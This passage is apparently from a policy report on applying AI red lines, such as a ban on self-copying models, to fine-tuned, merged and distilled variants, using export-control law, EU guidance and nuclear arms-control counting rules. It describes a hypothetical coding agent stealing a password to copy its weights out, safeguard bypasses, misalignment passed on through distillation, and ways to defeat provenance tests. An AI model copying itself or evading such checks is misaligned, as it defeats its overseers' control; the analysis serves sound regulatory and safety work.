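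A related objection is that a finding about model weights would show what a model could do but not what it had done. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 can have the same underlying abilities and still respond differently to the same request, because a classifier stops one of them. This matters less if the rule forbids the ability itself, but then the drafters have to decide how much effort a tester may use to elicit the ability for it to count. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses, so if one successful bypass were enough, every current model might be in breach.

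Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale that would avoid this result. It would score a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. That seems a sensible way to decide which bypasses to fix first. If the scale were used to judge the weights, however, the verdict could change while the weights stayed the same, because the score for going beyond existing tools falls whenever a rival releases a comparable model. That would remove much of the appeal of charging a fixed object.

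Charging the weights also affects people who did nothing wrong. Nobody accused Legion of helping hackers, but it lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their internal tools and automatic fallback settings for hidden connections to either model. Some firms may not have known they depended on the models.

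### Weights that anyone can download

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled or could cut off. If the company had published the weights, it could have closed its own service and asked others to delete their copies, but it could not have forced them to. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any business can download and run on its own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such releases make it futile to deny rivals access to American models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* is more cautious, arguing that the new Chinese models had not been shown to match Mythos and that export controls could still gain time.

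After the weights are published, a government can still order download sites to remove the file and forbid companies within its reach to run it. The sites could recognise exact copies by their hash, but changing one number in the file changes the hash. Statistical tests would still identify the model in a public service, but they don't help when someone runs it privately and doesn't answer auditors' questions.

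A rule aimed at weights is therefore most likely to work before publication, when one organisation still holds every copy. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover them. Such restrictions could keep future weights in China but would not recover the copies of GLM-5.2 that people abroad had already downloaded.

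## Fine-tuned and distilled models, and the export-control rules for derived items

Companies that download a model's weights often change them. They may fine-tune the model on their own data or merge it with another model by averaging the two sets of weights. They may also distill it, which means training a different model on its answers. If an inspector has found that the original model can plan how to copy itself and then do it, someone has to decide whether that finding still holds for the altered or newly trained model.

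Export lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem, because foreign manufacturers put American parts into some products and use American machines to make others. US law has a rule for each case. Under the de minimis rule, the regulations cover a foreign product if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value. Under the foreign direct product rule, they cover a product made with controlled US technology or equipment, even if it contains no US content.

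### The de minimis rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets out the calculation in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the regulations on which items US export law covers. As they stood on 17 August 2026, an exporter had to take four steps:

1. List the US-origin items in the foreign product, and keep only those that would themselves need a licence for the destination.
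2. Value those items at their fair market price where the manufacturer makes the product, and value the product at its fair market price where it is sold.
3. Divide the value of the controlled US content by the value of the product, and multiply by 100.
4. Compare the result with the limit, which is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few, such as Iran and North Korea.

A product at or below the limit is outside the regulations. Some US content has no such allowance. For instance, foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled US encryption technology is covered however small the US share is. A company that relies on the rule for technology must report its calculation to the bureau and wait 30 days for any objection.

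The regulations generally don't cover "published" software and technology, meaning those that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. A foreign company that fine-tunes openly published American weights is therefore building on something with no controlled content. The calculation matters only for closed weights that need a licence.

Suppose a foreign company lawfully buys such weights for $2 million, fine-tunes them and sells the result for $10 million. The US share of the price is 20%, so the company can sell the model to most countries without an American licence, though not to Iran. If competition forces the price down to $5 million, the US share rises to 40% and the same model needs a licence almost everywhere.

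The $2 million figure is optimistic because leading developers rarely sell their closed weights. When no market price exists, the regulations allow another reliable method, such as one based on production costs. If the weights cost $200 million to train, valuing them at that cost makes the US share of a $10 million product 2,000%.

### Other ways to measure the share

One could try to measure the American share of the model itself instead of its price. The table does this for three hypothetical models derived from controlled US weights, which took 2 × 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to train. The fine-tuned model adds 10^23 operations of training. The merged model is a weighted average of the US weights (20%) and those of a foreign model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train (80%). The distilled model starts from random weights and learns from the US model's answers, using 3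 × 10^24 operations of its own.

| Measure of US content | Fine-tuned | Merged | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| US numbers that survive unchanged | 0% if training altered every number, about 99% if the changes sit in a small add-on file | 0% | 0% |
| Weight in the averaging formula | Does not apply | 20% | Does not apply |
| Share of all training operations | 99.95% | 80% | 98.5% if the teacher's training counts, 0% if it doesn't |

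For the merged model, neither the 20% nor the 80% indicates how far it behaves like its American parent. The formula can also hide a shared ancestor. If both parents are fine-tuned versions of the same base, one can write them as base + a and base + b, and the merged model is then:

0.2 × (base + a) + 0.8 × (base + b) = base + 0.2a + 0.8b

The result still contains the whole base, although the formula seemed to give the American parent only a one-fifth share. If the base was also American, so was much of what the "foreign" parent contributed.

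The distilled model is the hardest case, because its file contains none of the teacher's weights. Under the guidance on calculating US-content shares, a US item counts as incorporated if it is essential to the product, normally sold with it and re-exported with it. A teacher that stays on a server in California is not re-exported with the distilled model, so it doesn't count. The guidance also excludes technology that a company used only to design or produce foreign software.

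But the Bureau of Industry and Security classified advanced weights as technology, and its rules for technology are broader, covering foreign technology "commingled with or drawn from" controlled US technology. Under separate bureau guidance, US technology keeps its US origin when someone abroad has "redrawn, used, consulted" it. A prosecutor could argue that a student model is drawn from its teacher, but would still have to show that the teacher's answers were controlled technology and put a monetary value on what was drawn from them.

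### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product was made, so it avoids the problem of shares. It applies if the product is the direct result of specified US technology or software. It also applies if the factory that made the product, or an essential piece of the factory's equipment, is the direct result of such technology. The US government can therefore control a chip that a foreign company makes abroad with American-designed machines. Most versions of the rule cover only certain destinations or users, and a covered product doesn't always need a licence.

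In January 2025 the bureau added a version for model weights. It covers weights produced abroad, whatever their destination, if they belong to a controlled category of advanced closed weights and were produced using listed advanced chips or computers. The link to the United States is therefore the hardware that produced the weights, not any American model they descend from.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a covered model remains covered after fine-tuning. A note to the rule includes foreign weights that someone has further trained or modified through "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". The bureau explained that this would hold even if the later training used unlisted chips.

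Merging models probably counts as one of the "other techniques", at least if one of the parents was already covered. Averaging two models' weights takes little computing power, so a rule that applied only to the last step would be very easy to avoid. The text doesn't address merging a covered model with an uncovered one, however, so the merged model might be covered even if the covered parent contributed only 1% of each weight.

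A distilled model is covered only if its own weights fall into the controlled category and were produced on listed chips. This version of the rule would not cover a student model trained on other hardware, even if every answer in its training data came from an American model.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule counted

The controlled category began at 10^26 training operations. The bureau used computing power as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It required a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, with an exception for many companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries or territories. It placed no new restrictions on using the models over the internet. (The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 went further, treating that kind of access as an export.)

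The bureau exempted openly published weights because it knew of no open model that had reached 10^26 operations and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the most capable published model, since a hostile government would have little reason to steal them. As open models improved, closed weights could therefore become exempt without anyone changing them.

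Under the bureau's rule, a model derived from published weights stayed exempt unless its additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference figure, whichever was higher. The reference figure appears to be the number of operations needed to match the best published model.

Take a published model that took 9 × 10^25 operations, and assume that 2.5 × 10^25 is the higher limit and no other exemption applies. A company fine-tunes it and keeps the new weights private:

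- With 2 × 10^25 additional operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. That is above the general threshold, but the derived model is exempt.
- With 3 × 10^25 additional operations, the company needs a licence to export the weights.
- With 2.2 × 10^25, the answer depends on which page one reads. The control entry exempts the model, but the bureau's explanation gives the limit as 2 × 10^25, which would not.

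The bureau also wrote a rule for distilled models. If more than 10% of a student model's training operations used unpublished data from a single teacher model, the student's developer had to add the operations that generated the data to the student's total. If the teacher's weights were unpublished, the developer had to add the teacher's own training operations as well.

The distilled model in the table used only 3 × 10^24 operations of its own, far below the threshold. All its training data came from a closed teacher, so the teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations count too, even though the two models share no weights. The student therefore exceeds the threshold.

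The 10% condition leaves a large gap, however. A laboratory may prefer to start from a base model it already has and use the teacher's answers only for the last stage of training. The bureau's text includes a formula for estimating the cost of training:

operations = 6 × number of weights × amount of training data

Suppose a student model has 100 billion weights and its original training took 3 × 10^24 operations. Training it on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's answers adds 6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.2% of the total. The teacher's training doesn't count, and the student stays far below the threshold. The laboratory would need about 560 billion tokens from the teacher to pass 10%. The condition also applies only to unpublished data, so a laboratory might avoid it by posting the answers online before training on them.

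The rule has no method for merged models, but its distillation note says that the same operation should not be counted twice. If two models share a base of 6 × 10^25 operations and each uses another 10^25, adding their totals gives 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, while counting the base once gives 8 × 10^25, which is below it. A regulator would therefore need to know which training the models share before it could calculate the total.

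### What became of the rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress.

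The bureau sent a final rule on AI to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An earlier government agenda had described the planned rule as a partial repeal with a simpler replacement. The provisions on model weights were still in the regulations in August. The US government has chosen not to apply its detailed rules on derived models, so nobody knows how well the counting would work in a real case.

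### Distillation as an accusation against companies

Distillation has become the subject of a diplomatic dispute. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

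An accusation of distillation concerns how a company obtained its training data. It can be true even if the resulting model is harmless, and a company can build a dangerous model without distillation. If a red line forbids models that can copy themselves, proof of distillation would not establish a breach. At most, it would give an inspector a reason to test the student model for abilities the teacher is known to have.

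China's draft export controls, which its commerce ministry published on 16 October 2026, also leave distillation largely unrestricted. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

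Both governments thus treated handing over a model differently from letting people query it. This distinction protects ordinary customers, but a laboratory can distil a model using only its answers. The American drafters partly addressed this by counting the teacher model's training when assessing the distilled model.

### The EU's one-third test

The EU instead addresses when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test, under which the company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

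A company that modifies a base model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations becomes a provider if it uses more than 10^25 operations, a third of the original amount. Companies often don't know how much computing power the original developer used. If they can't estimate it, and the EU classifies the original as a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

This test is easy to apply before training starts, because a company can calculate its computing budget in advance. But it measures effort, and small efforts can change a model's conduct a great deal. In the emergent misalignment experiments described earlier, 6,000 coding examples were enough to make GPT-4o give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but one can work out a similar case. For a model with 100 billion weights and 6,000 examples of 500 tokens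 each, the training takes:

6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^6 = 1.8 × 10^18 operations

The EU threshold in the example is more than five million times higher, so a company could fine-tune the model until its developer would not recognise it and still not become a provider under this test.

Several modest changes can also add up. If three companies in turn each add 9 × 10^24 operations to the same base model, their combined work is nearly as large as the original training, even though each company adds less than a third of the original amount.

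A distilled student falls outside the test for another reason, which is that its developer does not modify the teacher's weights. The developer may still be a provider because it has made its own model, but the teacher does not affect that decision. If the student began as somebody else's base model, the one-third line depends on the computing power used to train that base. Two students with the same base and the same amount of training would therefore get the same result, even if one learned from the most capable model in the world and the other from a weak one.

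### Judging a modified model by what it does

An alternative is to test the model before and after the change. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed something similar in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models Based on Behavioural Changes* (2025). The AI Diffusion Rule partly reflected the same idea, since its exemption for weaker closed models depended on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".

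The overall change in a model's behaviour is a poor measure for a red line, though. Teaching a model to answer in rhyme would alter nearly every response without making it more dangerous, while removing its refusal to copy itself might alter one response in a million. The second change might not show up in an aggregate benchmark score at all, so a regulator would have to test specifically for the forbidden behaviour.

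If a base model copies itself in 0.1% of test runs and a fine-tuned version does so in 5%, with the same scaffold and tasks, the regulator has good reason to investigate the company that did the fine-tuning, however little computing power it used. If both versions do it in 5% of runs, the fine-tuning probably isn't to blame, and the original developer has more to explain.

Testing takes more work than counting operations, and it gives a result only after the company has changed the model. That result can also be wrong. Dubiński and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. A sensible rule would probably use computing power to decide who must register in advance, and behaviour to decide whether the modified model has crossed a line. The one-third test alone is too lenient on small modifications to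 decide whether a model has crossed a line.

### Proving that one model comes from another

Any rule that passes a model's status to its descendants needs a way to identify them. Investigators with access to both models' weights can compare them directly, which works much better than checking a cryptographic hash, because any fine-tuning changes the hash.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, tested whether two models began from the same random numbers. A network's internal units can swap places without changing what it does, provided their connections move with them. In two models that began separately, there is no reason for unit 50 in one to resemble unit 50 in the other. The researchers therefore shuffled the units of one model many times and checked how often a shuffled version matched the other model as well as the real one did:

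p = (1 + number of shuffled versions that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled versions)

If none of 99 shuffled versions matches as well, p is 1%, meaning that unrelated models would match this closely at most 1% of the time. Across 210 pairs of open-weight models, the tests identified every related pair. A company could defeat the simplest versions by shuffling its own model's units, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a test that first works out which units correspond.

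*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for cases where an investigator can only query the suspect model. Language models tend to memorize text from late in their training better than text from earlier. If a suspect model predicts the original's late training text better than its early text, it probably descends from the original. The test gave very strong evidence of descent for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. It requires the original developer's record of the order of its training data, so a developer who wanted to deny a connection could withhold that record.

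Neither approach is designed to recognise a distilled student trained from its own random starting weights. Such a student is independent of its teacher in the sense that Zhu and colleagues test. An accuser would have to rely on other evidence, such as records of who requested millions of answers from the teacher, or the student's training data.

### Traits that pass through distillation

Even the training data may not show what a student model has picked up. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that broke the required format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

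More worrying traits passed on in the same way. A student whose teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1% for students of normal teachers. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data.

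The mathematics suggests why this happens. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights and that the teacher then changes by a small amount, T. Write J for the matrix that describes how a small change in the weights changes the outputs. The teacher's outputs then shift by about JT. If the student takes one small training step to imitate them, its weights change by:

S = c × JᵀJT

Here c is a small positive number that sets the step size. The overlap between the two changes is T · S = c × |JT|², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, including strings of numbers, therefore moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it. The argument covers only small changes from a shared starting point. Consistent with this, the effect mostly disappeared in experiments where teacher and student came from different base models.

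When a student model has the same base as its teacher, this is a reason to apply a finding of misconduct by the teacher to the student until new tests clear the student, even if the training data looks harmless and there was very little training. The case is much weaker when a Chinese laboratory trains its own base model on Claude's answers. That student can still learn abilities the answers openly demonstrate, but there is little evidence that it would also absorb Claude's hidden traits.

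## Arms control rules that judge a whole type by one test

When an inspector finds that one model can copy itself, someone has to decide whether to suspect that related models can too. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with nuclear missiles in the 1970s. One missile can carry several warheads, but a satellite photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many. Neither government would let the other inspect its silos.

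The negotiators therefore mostly gave up trying to establish what each weapon carried. Under a type rule, they treated what one missile had done in a test as true of every missile of that type. Under a counting rule, they assigned each weapon a fixed number of warheads, whether or not it carried that many.

### SALT II

In June 1979, Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side at most 820 launchers for land-based missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), warheads that one missile can send to different targets. Under the treaty text published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the two governments would monitor each other by "national technical means", such as satellites, and would not use deliberate concealment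 to obstruct this monitoring.

The statements accompanying the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Federation of American Scientists, 1979) set out the type rule. Once a country had flight-tested a missile with two or more independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the country had also tested it with one warhead. If a single launcher had contained or fired such a missile, every launcher of that type counted too, except those used only for testing and training. A country could put just one warhead on the missile, but the launcher would still count toward its limit of 820.

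Relying on flight tests was sensible, because other countries can observe them from far away and few generals would rely in war on a missile that had never flown. Senator John Glenn nevertheless raised a weakness at a November 1977 hearing, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). He said a country could test a missile with four or five warheads while the mechanism that held them had room for 50 or 75. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance replied that using an untested system would be a terrible risk.

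Bombers needed a different rule, since aircraft with the same basic design can do different jobs. SALT II allowed a country to exempt aircraft of a heavy-bomber type if they had "functionally related observable differences". These were visible features indicating that the aircraft could not perform a heavy bomber's mission, so a cosmetic change such as new paint would not have been enough. The other side also had to be able to verify the features by national technical means. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 tanker aircraft such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

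### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule for launchers caused a dispute over two Soviet missile fields in what is now Ukraine. Fred Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in his 1976 *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the fields had 180 launchers between them. All were of the type that Washington associated with the SS-19, a missile with MIRVs. American intelligence indicated that some held the older SS-11, but had "no hard evidence on the mix". Soviet negotiators said that more of the launchers held missiles without MIRVs than with them, and wanted the fields treated as a special case.

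Carter wanted to count all 180. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, visiting him in September 1977, called the problem "artificially contrived", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He said that launchers for missiles with MIRVs had distinctive features that American satellites could see. But he agreed to count every launcher in both areas, a decision he described as painful, taking into account Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on fitting heavy missiles with MIRVs.

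If the Soviet description of the mix was accurate and still held when the treaty was signed, at least 91 launchers without such missiles counted toward the ceiling of 820, taking up 11% of it. The Soviet Union accepted this because it wanted a treaty, and the United States no longer had to find out what was in each silo.

### START I

START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, went further and gave every missile type a number of warheads. The limit of 6,000 applied to these "attributed" warheads (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*). The two sides agreed on the numbers for existing missiles. For a new type, the number was the most warheads its owner had ever flight-tested it with. If a missile simulated releasing a warhead during a test, that counted as a warhead too.

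The negotiators also partly dealt with Glenn's objection. For most new types, they set a minimum based on what the missile could lift:

minimum warheads = 40% of the missile's throw-weight ÷ weight of its lightest tested warhead, rounded down

Throw-weight is roughly the weight a missile can deliver toward its targets. Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and its lightest warhead weighs 150 kilograms. The formula divides 40 percent of the throw-weight, or 800 kilograms, by 150 kilograms to get 5.3, so the missile counts as having at least five warheads even if its owner has tested it with only three.

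A bomber could carry far more warheads than the number attributed to it. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, and the first 180 Soviet ones as eight. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one. SALT II had capped the main American bombers at 20 long-range cruise missiles each, so 150 bombers loaded to that level would have carried 3,000 missiles but counted as 1,500 warheads.

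A country could also lower the number of warheads attributed to an existing missile type, within limits. If it lowered the number by more than two, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one, because it could have refilled any empty places on the old platform later.

**What made a missile new.** These rules depended on what counted as a type, since a country could otherwise avoid a high number by making a trivial change to a missile and renaming it. This had already caused a dispute under SALT II, which allowed each side one new type of land-based missile and treated a missile as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed from existing types by more than 5%. Washington accused Moscow of building a second new type, the SS-25, which Moscow called a permitted upgrade of the older SS-13. Neither country ratified SALT II, but both observed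 it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Reagan administration cited the SS-25 among the Soviet violations when it abandoned the treaty.

START I had stricter thresholds, set out in the State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*. A missile was new if it differed from every earlier type in at least one of these ways:

- a different number of stages, or a different type of propellant in any stage
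- a launch weight or length at least 10% different
- a first stage at least 5% different in diameter
- a throw-weight at least 21% higher, together with a change of at least 5% in the length of the first stage

The American government's explanation, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, is that the thresholds were meant to require a "significant effort", including engineering work and flight tests, before a country could claim a new type. Moving a missile from a silo to a submarine did not make it a new type, and all missiles of that type would then count as both land-based and submarine-based.

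The definitions also put the burden of proof for large bombers on their owner. Any bomber of a type with a wing and body area above 310 square metres, seen from above, counted as a heavy bomber unless its owner gave the other side enough information to convince it that the aircraft had neither the range nor the weapons of one.

### New START

Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the two countries counted the actual warheads on their deployed missiles. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* contrasts this with START I, which counted each missile and bomber as "associated with" a certain number of warheads. New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

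Inspectors made this possible. They could visit a base, choose a missile and count the objects on its front end. The owner was allowed to cover these objects, so the inspectors learned how many warheads the missile carried but not how the warheads were built.

The treaty still counted each bomber as a fixed number of warheads, now one, according to the text published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that this could be too high or too low. Bombers normally sit at their bases with no nuclear weapons aboard, so even one is an overstatement, but many weapons may be in storage nearby. The New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that, because of this rule, the treaty might not reduce operational warheads at all. Fifty bombers with 20 cruise missiles each would count as 50 warheads instead of 1,000.

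The most exact of the counting rules also depended most on the two governments letting in each other's inspectors. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *New START*.

### Two disputes under the INF Treaty

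The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Because the treaty permitted none of these missiles, a dispute over how to classify a weapon was also an accusation of cheating, whereas a wrongly counted silo under SALT II used up part of a quota. The same would be true of disputes over an AI red line, which would also set the permitted number at zero.

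**Russia's 9M729 missile.** The INF Treaty let a country test a sea- or air-launched cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land, provided the launcher was only for tests and looked different from forbidden launchers. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, accused Russia of exploiting this rule. He said Russia had first flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test on its own could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

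Russia denied that the missile could fly that far. In January 2019 its defence ministry showed the missile's canister and launcher to journalists and foreign military attachés. It described the 9M729 as an upgrade of a permitted missile, with a heavier warhead and a maximum range of 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, and said that nobody could establish a missile's range by looking at it on the ground.

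In principle, the treaty's type rules covered this trick. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, regardless of how far it flew in a particular test, and one missile's range counted as the range of its whole type. But the United States had to prove that both sets of tests had used the same type of missile, and it never published the intelligence behind its claim.

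Carter and Gromyko had each anticipated something like this when they met in 1977. Carter worried that a country could test a new missile and add warheads it had already tested elsewhere. Gromyko worried that a cruise missile tested only from aircraft could quickly be mass-produced for use on land.

American warships use the Mk-41 launcher to fire several kinds of missile, including Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States also installed a land version in Romania, and began building a second site in Poland, to intercept ballistic missiles. Russia argued that the land version was forbidden because a launcher that could fire Tomahawks at sea could also fire them on land.

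The United States replied that the treaty exempted interceptors and that no Mk-41 on land had ever contained or launched a ground-launched cruise missile. It added that the European sites lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. On this view, the treaty applied to the complete installation, of which the launcher was only one component.

The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States fired a cruise missile from a Mk-41 launcher on an island off California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said the tested system was different from the one in Romania. The test showed that Russia was right that a Mk-41 could fire such a missile from land, but not that the Romanian site could have done so without changes.

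The two governments disagreed about what could be found in breach. Russia's argument, that a shared component is dangerous wherever it appears, resembles an accusation against model weights. The American reply resembles a developer's defence that its product lacks the tools to use an ability the weights may have.

### Applying the rules to a model family

None of the AI laws or red-line proposals described so far contains a full type rule, so applying one to a model family is only an analogy. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest, since a covered model stayed covered after fine-tuning, but it governed exports and did not depend on the model's observed behavior.

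Suppose a treaty bans models that can copy themselves without permission. A developer has made five variants of one base model. In a test, the first of them, a coding agent, finds a password and copies its weights to an outside server. Nobody has tested the other four for this. Under a rule modelled on SALT II, all five variants and the base model would count as able to copy themselves. The developer would have a different argument for exempting each of the rest:

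| Variant | What the developer changed | Argument for an exemption | Problem with the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot | Trained it on customer conversations and sells it without tools | It cannot run commands | Anyone with the weights can add tools |
| Phone version | Rounded the weights to save memory | It may have lost the ability | Rounding often changes behaviour very little |
| Translator | Trained it heavily on translation | It may no longer plan long tasks | Only a test would show this |
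| Cautious agent | Trained it to refuse to copy itself | It refuses | Further training or a clever prompt may undo the refusal |

Defining a type as one exact file would let the developer escape the finding by changing a single number, while defining it as everything the company makes would extend the finding to models unrelated to the coding agent. A middle course is to treat all descendants of the same base model as one type, which would require the ancestry tests described in the previous section.

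The drafters would also need a threshold for when a model's descendant becomes a new type. START I used physical measurements that were hard to change without redesigning the missile. The amount of additional training, which the EU's one-third test uses, is a poor substitute because even a lot of training may leave a particular ability unchanged. Selling a chatbot as a coding agent shouldn't create a new type, just as moving a missile to a submarine did not.

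Under START I, a missile that simulated releasing a warhead during a test counted as having released one. By the same logic, an agent that copied itself to a fake server in a sealed test environment would count as having copied itself, even though no copy left the environment.

The dispute over the 9M729 suggests that the treaty could also require the developer to run a combined test whenever separate tests have shown all the steps needed for unauthorised copying. For example, the coding agent might find and use a password in one test, then copy its weights in another after the tester has supplied a password. Neither test would show unauthorised copying. The two results together would not prove that the agent can do it either, because an agent that can do each step may still fail to combine them.

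An exempt variant would need an observable difference, meaning a feature that an inspector could check and that prevents the forbidden behaviour. A new name or a different cryptographic hash would not qualify, because neither prevents the behaviour. The chatbot's lack of tools is a real difference while the developer runs it on its own servers, where an inspector can examine its connections, but it means little once customers can download the weights and add tools themselves.

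The cautious agent's refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can refuse to do something it is able to do. START I dealt with the same problem by making countries destroy the old warhead platform, so that they couldn't choose to use it again. Nobody has a similarly reliable way to remove an ability from model weights. Researchers can try further training, but they then have to show that training on a few more examples won't restore the ability.

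Applied to AI, START I's rule on large bombers would put the burden of rebutting the presumption on the developer, which has the weights, the training records and the staff to run tests. To exempt the translator, the developer would have to satisfy the regulator that it could not copy itself. The regulator should be able to repeat the tests, since a developer protecting its product could choose easy ones. New START is a useful precedent because its inspectors could count warheads under covers. Similarly, an inspector can send prompts to a model and count the results without taking a copy of the weights.

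The presumption works less well when somebody else made the variant. If a small company fine-tuned the translator from published weights, the presumption would apply to a firm that did not run the original test and may not be able to afford its own. Requiring the base model's developer to publish the test, so that others could run it on their versions, would be fairer.

### What over-counting costs

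A type rule is worth having only if the untested variants are likely enough to share the behaviour. Let p be the chance that a variant does, H the harm from leaving such a variant on the market, and C the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting an untested variant is better than leaving it alone if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + H)

If missing a dangerous variant is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, a variant should be restricted when the chance that it is dangerous is above 10%. The phone version would probably be above that threshold, since rounding the weights changes so little, but the translator might not be. This is an argument for defining "type" narrowly when the forbidden behaviour is a nuisance and broadly when it could be a catastrophe.

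The calculation leaves out the option of testing the variant. At p = 10%, the expected cost is 0.9C whether the regulator restricts the variant or leaves it alone, so a reliable test is better than either if it costs less than 0.9C. American officials in 1977 had no such test for the silos at Derazhnya. For an AI model, running a few thousand trials will usually cost far less than withdrawing a product that people depend on.

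A type rule for AI therefore makes more sense as a temporary presumption than as a final verdict. The finding about the coding agent would justify holding back the other variants, or restricting their tools, until somebody had tested them with varied prompts and scaffolds, but it would not justify banning them permanently.

### Where the analogy fails

Building a missile silo takes months of digging in view of satellites, so a limit of 820 launchers could be checked. Someone with a model's weights can make 820 copies in an afternoon. A regulator would learn very little about danger by counting copies, and destroying some of them would achieve almost nothing while one remained. However, a type rule is more accurate for exact copies of weights than for missiles, since two missiles from the same factory may differ inside.

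AI models also change much faster than missiles. SALT II, which was meant to run until the end of 1985, allowed each side one new type of land-based missile. An AI developer could release a new fine-tuned version every week, and other people can make their own from published weights. A commission in which two governments had to agree on every new type could not keep up. Letting new versions inherit their parent model's status would help, but the regulator would still face a growing queue of requests for exemptions.

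The variants may look identical from the outside. START I required distinguishing features that satellites or inspectors could see, whereas an inspector of AI models would need access to the servers or one of the error-prone statistical tests described earlier.

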